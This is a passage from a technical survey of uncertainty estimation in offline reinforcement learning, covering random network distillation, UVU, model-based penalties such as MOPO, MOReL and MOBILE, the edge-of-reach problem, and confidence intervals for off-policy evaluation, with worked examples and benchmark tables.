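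Zanger, Wu and colleagues proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) that this holds for infinitely wide networks trained on a fixed dataset. An RND network with K outputs, each with its own random target, behaves like an ensemble of K + 1 networks. More outputs make the estimate steadier, reducing its standard deviation from 141% of its mean with one output to 25% with 32. The researchers also designed a target network for which each error is a sample from an exact Bayesian posterior. In a test with ten training points, the gap between RND and ensembles shrank as the networks grew wider.

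Infinitely wide networks do not learn new internal features, and it is still unclear how well the result applies to ordinary networks. RND would also share the ensemble's weaknesses, such as uncertainty estimates whose scale depends on the initial weights.

### SAC-RND and the shape of the penalty

In offline learning, the RND error can serve as a penalty. In an early attempt, Rezaeifar and co-authors found that it did not distinguish unfamiliar actions well enough. But when Nikulin and colleagues repeated that study's main experiment on a dataset for the two-legged walker, RND separated recorded actions from random or perturbed ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 Q-functions. The earlier code had made the predictor two layers smaller than the random network, which may have left it unable to match that network's outputs on the recorded data. Nikulin and colleagues could not confirm this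 because the original settings were not published.

Yet a straightforward version scored below CQL. To find out why, they removed the Q-functions and trained a policy almost solely to minimise the RND error. Since recorded actions have the lowest error, the policy should have learned to copy them. Instead the error stayed high, and in some runs the policy moved further from the recorded actions.

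The cause was how the random network combined the state with the action. Joining them into one list of inputs, the usual choice, produced an error surface whose slope was noisy and pointed towards the recorded actions only from close by. The penalty could detect a bad action without showing the policy how to improve it. Nikulin and colleagues switched to *feature-wise linear modulation*, or FiLM, in which the network processes the action and the state rescales and shifts its internal features h:

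h → c(s) × h + d(s)

In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, the slope then pointed smoothly towards the right actions from everywhere. On the robot datasets, the policy learned to copy the recorded behaviour.

Their full algorithm, SAC-RND, first trains the RND networks, then freezes them. It uses SAC-N's target with two Q-functions, but subtracts αb(s′, a′) from the estimated value of the next state and action. The term b is the RND error, rescaled to be comparable across datasets, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The policy's training objective includes the same penalty.

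| Benchmark | SAC-RND | Best ensemble | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 18 datasets | 85.2 | 85.2 (EDAC) | 73.6 (CQL) |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 76.6 | 83.6 (MSG) | 63.0 (IQL) |

The locomotion row leaves out methods that lack scores for some datasets. A million steps took 20 minutes, far less than with 500 Q-functions but about the same as with ten. SAC-RND was sensitive to α, whose best value ranged from 0.1 to 25 across the locomotion datasets. The researchers estimated that a user would need to try at least five policies in the real environment to get satisfactory results.

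### Universal value-function uncertainties

RND judges one state and action at a time. In the earlier example of a well-recorded corridor that leads to a barely known gamble, it would report almost no uncertainty about entering the corridor. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, changed the training so that the error also reflects gaps in the data further ahead. Their method, UVU, again has a fixed random network g and a learner u, but u learns from temporal-difference targets with an artificial reward:

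r_g = g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′)

Adding up these rewards along a path gives g(s₀, a₀) − γg(s₁, a₁) + γg(s₁, a₁) − γ²g(s₂, a₂) + …, and all terms after the first cancel. The random network g is therefore the exact Q-function for the artificial reward. If the data cover everything the policy would do, u can recover g. Otherwise u differs from g, and (u − g)² is the uncertainty estimate. Both networks also take a description of the policy or task as an input, so one model works for many policies.

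Suppose the records follow a chain of three states, always with action a, and the policy being evaluated takes an unrecorded action b in the third state. If u is stored in a table instead of a network, its value for b in that state never changes from its starting value, which might differ from g by 3. This error is multiplied by γ at each step back along the chain. With γ = 0.7, the error is 2.1 in the second state and 1.47 in the first, and the squared errors are 4.4 and 2.2. RND would give almost zero for both states, because the records contain action a there.

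Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of Q-functions, each trained on its own temporal-difference targets. The proof assumes a fixed dataset and fixed policies. As with RND, M outputs correspond to M + 1 ensemble members.

UVU detects actions that are missing from the data but, like such an ensemble, it can miss the possibility that recorded outcomes were lucky. In the example of the machine with five recorded fast steps and no breakage, the records under the policy "always fast" lead only from the working state back to itself, so a tabular u recovers g exactly and the estimated uncertainty is zero. The true posterior variance, with a uniform prior on breakage, is 19.5.

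Zanger and colleagues tested UVU in GoToDoor, a grid world where an agent earns 1 each time it opens the door of a requested colour. The behaviour policy was competent when that door was on the south or west wall, and acted on a random Q-network when the door was on the north or east wall. At the start of each test, the agent could reject four of six colours and then had to perform one of the remaining tasks. An agent with a good uncertainty estimate should reject the tasks that the data cover badly. The table gives average returns by maximum grid size.

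| Method | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| RND with a second Q-function | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| The same, plus one-step RND error | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

UVU matched the ensemble of 35, with overlapping confidence intervals on the largest grid. It trained one ordinary Q-function and one learner with 512 outputs, and Zanger and colleagues report that it used substantially less computation. RND needed a second Q-function to add up novelty over later steps. That Q-function received novelty rewards only for recorded actions, where they are close to zero, and it did worse than random rejection. Adding the RND error for the current state and action to the second Q-function's output recovered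 most of the lost performance.

The scores come from the best policy found during each training run, and the researchers tuned every method on the largest grid, which an offline user could not do. They used the uncertainty estimates only to generate training targets and reject tasks, so the experiment does not show how UVU would work as a penalty on actions.

### Four requirements

Charpentier and colleagues set out four requirements for uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning:

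1. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment.
2. Choosing actions by sampling from the epistemic distribution should lead to faster learning than sampling from the aleatoric one.
3. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training one.
4. Sampling from the epistemic distribution should also work better in altered test environments.

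They added four kinds of uncertainty estimate to DQN: dropout, an ensemble, *deep kernel learning* and PostNet. In deep kernel learning, a network condenses the state into a few features, and a Gaussian process predicts the value from them. A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from known points. PostNet is an evidential network that bases its count of imaginary observations on how common similar states were in training.

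| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Falls with training | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Faster learning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Higher in unfamiliar environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Better in altered environments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Deep kernel learning did not meet the second and fourth requirements because it does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The assessments are based on theory and on experiments with CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, in which the agents kept interacting with the environment.

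PostNet's success is compatible with the criticism of evidential training. The experiments rescaled each method's uncertainty to between 0 and 1, so they tested whether uncertainty rose or fell, not how large it was. Falling uncertainty may only mean that the network is approaching the fixed target that Shen and colleagues identified. The unfamiliar environments used to test the third requirement were pure noise, which is easier to recognise than a plausible but unrecorded treatment. The experiments also disturbed the agent's actions, which is the case closest to offline learning, but none of the methods had a guarantee there.

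### Cost and coverage compared

| Method | What it needs | Kind of uncertainty | Includes doubt about later states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with independent targets | One trained network per member | Ignorance | Yes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network, many passes | Both, but ignorance may not shrink | No explicit mechanism |
| Evidential network | One network, one pass | Both, but the split is unreliable | Not in PostNet, whose count depends on the current state |
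| Deep kernel learning | One network and a Gaussian process per action | The two kinds mixed | No explicit mechanism |
| RND | A fixed network and a trained predictor | Ignorance, as novelty | Only if later penalties enter the targets, as in SAC-RND |
| UVU | A fixed network and a trained learner | Ignorance, as gaps in the data | Yes, for the policy given as input |

RND and UVU need compute beyond what the Q-functions that choose the actions already use. For small networks, the timings from Nikulin and colleagues give little reason to avoid an ensemble of ten. RND and UVU save a lot of compute when the task would otherwise need hundreds of ensemble members or when each network takes a lot of compute to train.

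## Learned models of the environment

Many methods, including NEUBAY, learn a model of the environment and train the policy in simulation. The model's training targets are all observed outcomes, unlike temporal-difference targets. But a policy trained in simulation tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, so these methods need to estimate the model's uncertainty.

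### Training a probabilistic ensemble

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PETS, whose type of model most later methods copied. PETS trains five neural networks. Each takes a state and an action, and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every component of the next state. For one component, training minimises the sum over the records of

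(μ − s′)²/σ² + log σ²

The first term penalises errors, but less heavily where the network predicts a large variance. The second term stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. If the squared error averages 4 for some kind of input, the best σ² for that kind of input is also 4.

Each of the five networks predicts a mean and a variance. The variance represents randomness in the outcomes, while disagreement among the five means represents uncertainty due to limited data. Each network trains on its own bootstrap resample of the records, so the means should agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce.

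Neither the predicted variance σ² nor the resampling is fully reliable. The loss does not control σ² away from the data, where Chua and colleagues found that it sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded, so they kept it within the range seen in training. Resampling can also fail when there are few records. If the machine from earlier sections survived all five recorded fast steps, every resample of those steps is identical, so all five networks can predict survival with almost no noise.

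### Simulating experience

PETS uses the networks to choose each action:

1. It makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each one to a network.
2. For a candidate sequence of actions, it repeatedly draws each particle's next state from the distribution that its network predicts.
3. It scores the sequence by the average reward over the particles, and searches for better sequences.
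4. It takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

If each particle keeps the same network throughout, the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. Suppose one network's particles end at positions 4 and 6, and another's at 9 and 11. The variance within each network is 1, which reflects randomness in the environment. The networks' average positions are 5 and 10, and the variance between these averages, 6.25, reflects a lack of knowledge about the environment.

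PETS learned by running new trials, and on HalfCheetah it needed an eighth as much data as soft actor-critic. Networks that represented both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty did best on every task except balancing a pole, and a single network that represented neither did worst. The type of model affected performance much more than the method of simulating particles.

Offline methods usually train a policy instead of planning each action. Most follow MBPO, an online algorithm that Janner and co-authors introduced in 2019. MBPO starts from a recorded state, simulates a few steps under the current policy, and trains soft actor-critic on a mix of real and simulated steps.

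### MOPO: a penalty on simulated rewards

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, added an uncertainty penalty to this procedure. Their argument begins with the gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return:

1. Let W_j be the expected return if the first j steps follow the model and the rest follow the real environment. W₀ is then the real return, and W_j approaches the model's return as j grows.
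2. W_j and W_(j+1) differ in only one transition. Their difference is γ^(j+1) times the average of G(s, a), which is the expected real value of the next state under the model minus the same quantity under the true probabilities.
3. Adding up these differences gives the whole gap, which is the expected discounted sum of γG along the policy's path in the model.

If the model predicts that the machine never breaks, running fast for one step and slowly afterwards has a return of 11 in the model and 9.2 in reality. The next state is worth 10 in the model and 8 on average in reality, so G = 2 and γG = 1.8, which is the difference between the two returns.

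MOPO therefore trains the policy on the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

If λu is at least γ|G| everywhere, the penalised return in the model is never higher than the real return. Yu and colleagues also proved that the learned policy's real return falls short of any comparison policy's by at most 2λ times the sum of u along the comparison policy's path in the model. A similar guarantee by Jin and colleagues uses a sum along the optimal policy's path in the real environment.

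Since G depends on unknown real values, the theory replaces it with a bound based on the distance between the learned and true transition probabilities. This can be extremely cautious. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a model that misplaces 5% of the probability could require a penalty of 4.95, almost five times the largest possible reward. A learner can't measure that distance anyway, so the practical algorithm uses

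u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

where Σᵢ contains the noise levels that network i predicts. The penalty is therefore based on the largest predicted noise, the part of the output that represents chance.

An argument based on ignorance does not justify this choice. After five lucky fast steps, the networks predict almost no noise, so the penalty is close to zero when it should be at least 1.8. After 5,000 fast steps in which the machine breaks at its true rate, the model is nearly exact, but its predicted standard deviation for whether the machine still works is 0.4. More data would not reduce that penalty. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator has no theoretical guarantee.

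The penalty still worked on Yu and colleagues' benchmarks, probably because the simulated physics is deterministic. There is no randomness to learn, so the predicted noise mostly reflects the network's fitting errors. They compared the penalty with others on two D4RL datasets and on two tasks that required behaviour different from the recorded running. The table gives average returns.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed data | Walker, mixed data | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, running at 30° |
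|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted noise | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | Not available | 3,819 | Not available |

As a measure of uncertainty, predicted noise did about as well as disagreement on the D4RL data and better on the new tasks. On the jumping task, MOPO's return was more than twice the best in the dataset. But its ability to generalise was limited. When the four-legged ant had to run at 60° instead of 30°, MOPO's average return was 841, compared with 1,954 for the best recorded episode.

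Across 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, MOPO averaged a score of 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, which has no penalty, and 4.1 for soft actor-critic, which has no model. MOPO did badly on some narrow datasets. On the walker's medium data, for example, it scored 17.8, while a behaviour-regularised method scored 81.3.

Later accounts are sometimes imprecise about what MOPO measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic and estimated by ensemble disagreement. That description fits the purpose of the theory, but MOPO's main results used a different formula.

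### MOReL and MOBILE

*MOReL* (2020), by Kidambi and co-authors, divides states and actions into known and unknown regions. An unknown action in the simulation leads to an absorbing state called HALT, with a large negative reward of −κ. In theory, an action is unknown if the learned transition probabilities are too far from the true ones. In practice, as *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out, the test is whether any two networks disagree by more than a threshold:

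maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)‖ > threshold

This measure comes from the part of the output that represents ignorance.

Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. Suppose one uncertain step leads to a state worth 10, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 2. The step is worth 7 under MOPO, while MOReL forbids it if the disagreement is above the threshold. However, a large enough false reward can outweigh MOPO's penalty, whereas under MOReL no reward predicted beyond a forbidden step can raise that step's value.

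*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a forbidden region, but ends the simulation on entry and gives zero reward from then on. This discourages unknown actions only if continuing would have earned a positive return. In a task where every step has a negative reward, the policy could get a higher return by ending the simulation early.

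MOBILE, which Sun and co-authors introduced in 2023, measures disagreement about values instead of states:

1. Each network in the ensemble predicts a next state for the same state and action.
2. The Q-function turns each prediction into a temporal-difference target.
3. The standard deviation of these targets is the uncertainty.
4. The learner subtracts a multiple of it from the target used in training.

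Suppose two networks predict positions a metre apart. On an open floor, both positions may be worth 10, so MOBILE applies no penalty. Beside a staircase, one may be worth 10 and the other 4, which gives a standard deviation of 3 before discounting. MOReL's measure, the distance between the predictions, is the same in both places. MOBILE loses its advantage if the Q-function wrongly gives both positions beside the staircase the same value, because the penalty then disappears.

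The table gives average scores on newer versions of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores for MOPO and MOBILE. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) lists those for MOReL.

| Method | What it measures | Where the measure enters | Score |
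|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Largest predicted noise | Subtracted from the reward | 70.3 |
| MOReL | Largest disagreement about the next state | Marks a forbidden region | 64.4 |
| MOBILE | Disagreement about the temporal-difference target | Subtracted from the target | 80.0 |

MOPO's score is almost twice its original 36.7, partly because the newer datasets contain better behaviour. The methods also differ in tuning and implementation, so the table does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

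### Which measures track the model's errors

Lu and colleagues compared six penalties computed from the same ensembles. Two were the penalties used by MOPO and MOReL. Another two were the total variance of the ensemble's prediction, which combines chance and ignorance as in the law of total variance, and its square root, the standard deviation. The last two were the variance of the log-probability that the networks assign to a predicted next state, and the divergence between one network's distribution and that of the rest.

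They compared each penalty with the true error in two settings. In the first, the model predicted transitions from datasets that other policies had collected. In the second, they trained policies without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the model most overestimated, and replayed their simulated actions in the real simulator. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the penalty orders the errors perfectly.

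| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, replayed | Hopper, other data | Hopper, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-probability | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
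| Divergence from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first four measures performed similarly, which helps explain why MOPO could succeed with the "wrong" part of the output. All the environments were deterministic, so the comparison doesn't show which measures would ignore real randomness. On HalfCheetah, the correlations were clearly lower for the replayed rollouts, where an accurate penalty matters most.

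Adding networks raised the penalties of MOPO and MOReL, because both take a maximum over the ensemble, which tends to increase with ensemble size. A user who changes the ensemble size would therefore have to retune λ. The ensemble standard deviation and variance were much more stable. No ensemble size was best everywhere, and adding networks sometimes improved the ranking of errors but worsened the linear correlation.

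Longer rollouts made large errors more likely. These errors appeared as spikes rather than simply building up, and the simulation could return to realistic states afterwards. The ensemble standard deviation detected these spikes better than it detected distance from the data. It ranked a step with one of the largest 10% of errors above an ordinary step 90% of the time, compared with 79% for the 10% of steps farthest from the data. A model can be accurate in unfamiliar places, so penalising every unfamiliar action would discourage the use of some accurate predictions.

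Lu and colleagues then used the same settings on every dataset: 20-step rollouts, the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, and an automatically adjusted penalty weight λ. The average score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for their own run of MOPO on the older D4RL data. Tuning the penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the ensemble size for each dataset raised the average to 65.2. The tuned settings used the ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine datasets and MOPO's measure on three, with rollouts of up to 47 steps. This tuning relied on the real simulator, as NEUBAY's did.

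Later work has moved further from a fixed penalty and short rollouts. In NEUBAY, for example, Ni and colleagues used long rollouts and no penalty. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions whether it is possible to choose a single λ before knowing the task. In its experiments, policies with high predicted returns adapted better to changed tasks, while policies with low uncertainty did better on the original task.

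Its algorithm, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies with different balances between return and uncertainty, then chooses among them at each state once new trials begin. Training with many values of λ might not produce the same pool. For example, if three policies have predicted returns of 10, 4 and 0, and uncertainties of 10, 6 and 0, no value of λ makes the second policy the best.

### When a perfect model fails

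Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero when there is no noise or disagreement, so one experiment could represent every method that differs only in its penalty. The table also includes their own method, RAVL, and the averages cover nine datasets.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Penalty methods, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
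|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Short rollouts can leave the values of some states uncorrected. Suppose a corridor has numbered positions, the dataset covers positions 0 to 2, and each simulated rollout starts from one of these and takes two steps of at most one position each. A rollout can reach position 4, but only on its last step. The simulated data then contain moves into position 4 but no actions taken from it, so training uses the value of position 4 in targets but never corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*.

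If every position is worth 0 but the network values position 4 at 50, the target for moving there from position 3 is 0.9 × 50 = 45. The target one step earlier is 40.5, so the policy learns to head for position 4. A perfect model cannot prevent this, because the predicted movements are correct and only the value is wrong. In a neural network, raising the value of position 3 can also raise the value of position 4, and the estimates can then grow without limit.

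On one walker dataset, estimated values rose above 10 billion. Such values would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the simulated rewards averaged about 4, the same as the real ones. In a simpler test, an agent moved around a plane in rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Training failed even with perfect dynamics, but succeeded once Sims and colleagues supplied correct values for the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states used in training.

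RAVL drops the penalty on the model and instead uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble of Q-functions, with EDAC's term for keeping them diverse. The Q-functions disagree more at edge-of-reach states, so using the lowest estimate reduces the value assigned to those states. EDAC also discourages actions that differ from the recorded ones. RAVL does this less because its training data include simulated actions from the current policy.

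These results weaken the case that MOPO and its successors succeed because of their estimates of dynamics uncertainty. The penalties tend to be larger far from the dataset, where edge-of-reach states are also likely to be. A penalty could therefore raise scores by discouraging visits to those states, even if model errors did little harm. Either model errors or the edge-of-reach problem could also have caused the collapse on the ant task in Yu and colleagues' experiments without a penalty. The edge-of-reach problem may also help explain why NEUBAY benefited from longer rollouts.

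Dynamics uncertainty may still be useful. MOPO's penalty correlated with the variance among RAVL's Q-functions at only 0.27 to 0.49, so the two measures partly differ. Sims and colleagues note that models of the main benchmarks are already very accurate, and that other environments may have both problems. In tasks with camera images, RAVL did better when it kept a penalty on the model's disagreement.

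The conclusion is also less certain for MOReL. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MOReL's designers claimed it did not need severely shortened rollouts. In a noisy environment, MOPO's penalty would not vanish even with a perfect model, because the model would still predict the noise.

### Filtering simulated data

A learner can also discard doubtful simulated transitions. Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, tested several filters together in MoReBRAC, which adds simulated data to ReBRAC, the behaviour-regularised method described earlier. Each simulated transition has to pass three checks:

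1. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, checks whether the state and action resemble the training data.
2. A sensitivity check changes the input slightly and rejects the transition if the prediction changes too much.
3. A Monte Carlo dropout check makes three predictions and rejects the transition if they vary too much.

The method also reduces the rewards of accepted transitions that resemble the data less closely by dividing them by a factor. This would raise negative rewards instead of lowering them. For example, dividing −2 by 2 gives −1.

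Agand and Chen removed one part at a time and averaged the scores over three training runs.

| Part removed | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | |
| Autoencoder check | 29.6 | −61% |
| Reward reduction | 66.7 | −13% |
| Dropout check | 72.6 | −6% |
| Sensitivity check | 75.3 | −2% |

Without the autoencoder, the score fell far below the 76.3 that ReBRAC achieved with no simulated data, so using poorly filtered simulated data can be much worse than using none. But the autoencoder is also used to reduce rewards and decide when to end a rollout, so removing it may have disabled several safeguards at once. Removing dropout had a smaller effect, and on the walker it slightly raised the score. The autoencoder may have already caught most of the bad transitions.

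With every filter in place, MoReBRAC averaged 76.9, only 0.6 points above ReBRAC and slightly below SAC-RND's 77.2. It gained most on random data, scoring 23.0 against ReBRAC's 18.7, but scored lower on expert data, with 102.4 against 106.1. The gain on random data is hard to interpret because Agand and Chen trained the model and the autoencoder on a pool of D4RL datasets that included expert behaviour. A learner with only the random dataset would have no expert transitions to train its model on, and its autoencoder would not recognise such transitions as familiar.

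## Intervals for the value of an untried policy

A policy trained in a learned model may still fail in the real environment, and with only a fixed dataset, it can't be run there to find out. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data that one policy collected to estimate how well another, the *target policy*, would perform. An interval shows how far off the estimate may be.

### An average return or a single return

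A *confidence interval* is a range for the policy's average return, and a *prediction interval* is a range for the return of one future episode. If returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, and 400 episodes have an average return of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.6 to 10.4 and the 95% prediction interval runs from about 2 to 18. Four times as many episodes would halve the width of the confidence interval but barely change the prediction interval, because most of the prediction interval's width comes from random variation between episodes.

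A hospital choosing a treatment policy for all its patients needs the confidence interval, while a patient who asks what to expect needs the prediction interval.

### Importance sampling

If the target policy had collected the data, the average recorded return would be a fair estimate of its value. *Importance sampling* makes up for the difference between the policies by giving each episode a weight. Let p_e(τ) and p_b(τ) be the probabilities of an episode τ under the target and behaviour policies, and let G(τ) be its return. The target policy's value is

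V = Σ p_e(τ) G(τ) = Σ p_b(τ) × [p_e(τ)/p_b(τ)] × G(τ)

The second sum is an average over episodes from the behaviour policy, with each return multiplied by the ratio in brackets. Both policies act in the same environment, so the transition probabilities cancel and only the action probabilities remain:

ρ(τ) = Πₜ π_e(aₜ | sₜ)/π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

The estimate is the average of ρG over the n recorded episodes. It needs no model of the environment. It is unbiased if the behaviour policy has known action probabilities and sometimes takes every action that the target policy might take, and if no hidden confounder influenced the recorded actions.

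An estimate that is right on average can be far off for a single dataset. Suppose the behaviour policy again made ten random two-way choices in each episode, and the target policy follows one fixed sequence. On average, one episode in 1,024 matches that sequence and gets a weight of 1,024, while all other episodes get a weight of 0.

Suppose also that the target policy always earns exactly 1. A dataset of 1,000 episodes contains no match with probability 0.38, and the estimate is then 0. With one match it is 1.02, and with two it is 2.05. When there is no match, all the weighted returns are zero, so their standard error is zero and the usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 0 to 0. Bootstrap resampling gives the same interval, because every resample contains only zeros. These 95% intervals contain the true value only about 62% of the time.

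Two common variants help a little. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, so a single match gives an estimate of exactly 1, but it introduces some bias in small samples. *Per-decision* importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step. A reward at step 3 then counts if the first three actions match, which happens in one episode in eight, but a reward at step 10 still counts only if all ten match.

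### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* indicates how many episodes from the target policy itself would give an equally precise average:

ESS = (Σρᵢ)²/Σρᵢ²

The effective sample size is n if all the weights are equal. For four episodes with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is 1.6. In the ten-step example, the effective sample size is the number of matches.

A less extreme target policy gives a larger effective sample size, but the size still shrinks as episodes get longer. If the policy picks the action in the fixed sequence 60% of the time, each ratio is 1.2 or 0.8, and 1,000 ten-step episodes have an effective sample size of about 680. With the same policies, 1,000 episodes of 100 steps have an effective sample size of about 20.

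A high effective sample size can also be misleading. Suppose doctors give a new drug to one patient in 1,000, and the target policy would give it to half of patients. A dataset of 100 patients probably includes nobody who received the new drug. All the weights are then about 0.5, so the effective sample size is 100, even though the data contain no information about half of the target policy's decisions. The problem can be detected here from the average weight, which is about 0.5 but should be close to 1.

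### Bounds that hold with few episodes

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) addresses how to compute a lower bound on the policy's value that holds with a stated probability for any number of episodes. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound, but its margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted return. For the 60% policy over 100 steps, the largest weight is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million. With returns between 0 and 1 and 1,000 episodes, the margin is about three million.

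One method caps every weighted return at a threshold. If returns cannot be negative, capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the capped average is also a lower bound for the policy's value. The margin depends on the threshold and on the spread of the weighted returns in the data. A low threshold discards more of the value, but a high one widens the margin, so the method chooses the threshold using a separate part of the data.

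This lower bound holds even if the behaviour policy never takes some of the actions that the untried policy would take, because returns are non-negative and the missing episodes could only have raised the average. In the ten-step example without a match, the bound is at most 0, which is valid but uninformative.

The bound does not account for errors in the behaviour policy's probabilities, which often have to be estimated. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such errors affect DR-PPI, an interval method that also uses importance weights. In a simulated inventory problem, the behaviour policy chose among 11 actions with equal probability. Raising five of the assumed probabilities by 0.01 and lowering five others by the same amount reduced interval coverage from 96% to 90%. Errors of 0.03 reduced it to 72%.

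### Intervals from a fitted Q-function

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids products of ratios by learning the target policy's Q-function. Its temporal-difference target is r + γ Σ π_e(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′), the Q-learning target with the maximum replaced by an average over the target policy's actions. The estimated value is the average of Q over starting states and the actions the target policy would take there.

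Bootstrap resampling turns this estimate into an interval. The analyst draws n episodes with replacement, trains a new Q-function, and repeats this perhaps 200 times. The middle 95% of the resulting values form the interval. The method assumes that the data cover the target policy well and that the function class satisfies completeness. The interval then measures how much the estimate depends on which episodes are in the dataset, but it leaves out any error that all the resamples share.

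For example, the interval for "always fast" on the machine with five lucky fast steps is 20 to 20, but the true value is 7.1.

Mandyam and colleagues tried a bootstrapped Q-function on four problems, and its intervals missed the true value on all four. On HalfCheetah, the interval ran from 1,820 to 1,880, and the true value was 1,990. They count one of the four as a success, but that interval ends at 0.92 and the true value is 1.

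Central-limit results by Zhu, Dong and Lam make resampling unnecessary when a table can list all states and actions. As the data grow, the errors in the estimated Q-values approach a normal distribution whose covariance has an explicit formula:

Cov(Q̂) ≈ (I − γP)⁻¹ D (I − γP)⁻ᵀ

P contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next. D is diagonal, and its entry for each pair is the variance of r + γV(s′) divided by the number of records. The two outer factors carry these one-step errors back to earlier states.

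For the machine under "always fast", the one-step standard deviation is 2.57 and the outer factor is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.57. If 80 of 400 fast steps ended in a breakage, the standard error is 3.57 × 2.57/√400 = 0.46, and the 95% interval runs from 6.2 to 8.0. After the five lucky steps, the estimated variance is zero and the interval is again a single point.

The formula requires many visits to every relevant state and action. For the value of the best policy, the normal limit also requires one clearly best action in each state, since the maximum over tied actions is biased upwards. The interval does not account for errors that matter only in small samples or errors from a wrong choice of states.

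### Doubly robust estimates

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, each record contributes

Σₐ π_e(a | s) Q̂(s, a) + ρ(r − Q̂(s, a))

Suppose doctors gave a new drug to a random 10% of 1,000 patients, the drug works for 70% of people, and the target policy gives it to everyone. Plain importance sampling has a standard error of 0.081. If the model correctly predicts 70%, the doubly robust estimate has a standard error of 0.046. If the model wrongly predicts 50%, the standard error rises to 0.050, but the estimate is still 0.7 on average because the correction adds back the missing 0.2.

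A correct model also protects the estimate from errors in the weights. If the analyst believes that 20% of patients got the drug, the weights are 5 instead of 10, but the average estimate is still 0.7 as long as the model is right. If the model is wrong too, the average estimate is 0.6. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025) prove in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the bias of such a target is an average of the product of the two errors. In this example, half the correction is missing and the model is off by 0.2, so the bias is 0.1.

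For a sequence, the estimate applies the same correction at every step, working backwards from the end of the episode:

V_DR(s) = V̂(s) + ρ(r + γV_DR(s′) − Q̂(s, a))

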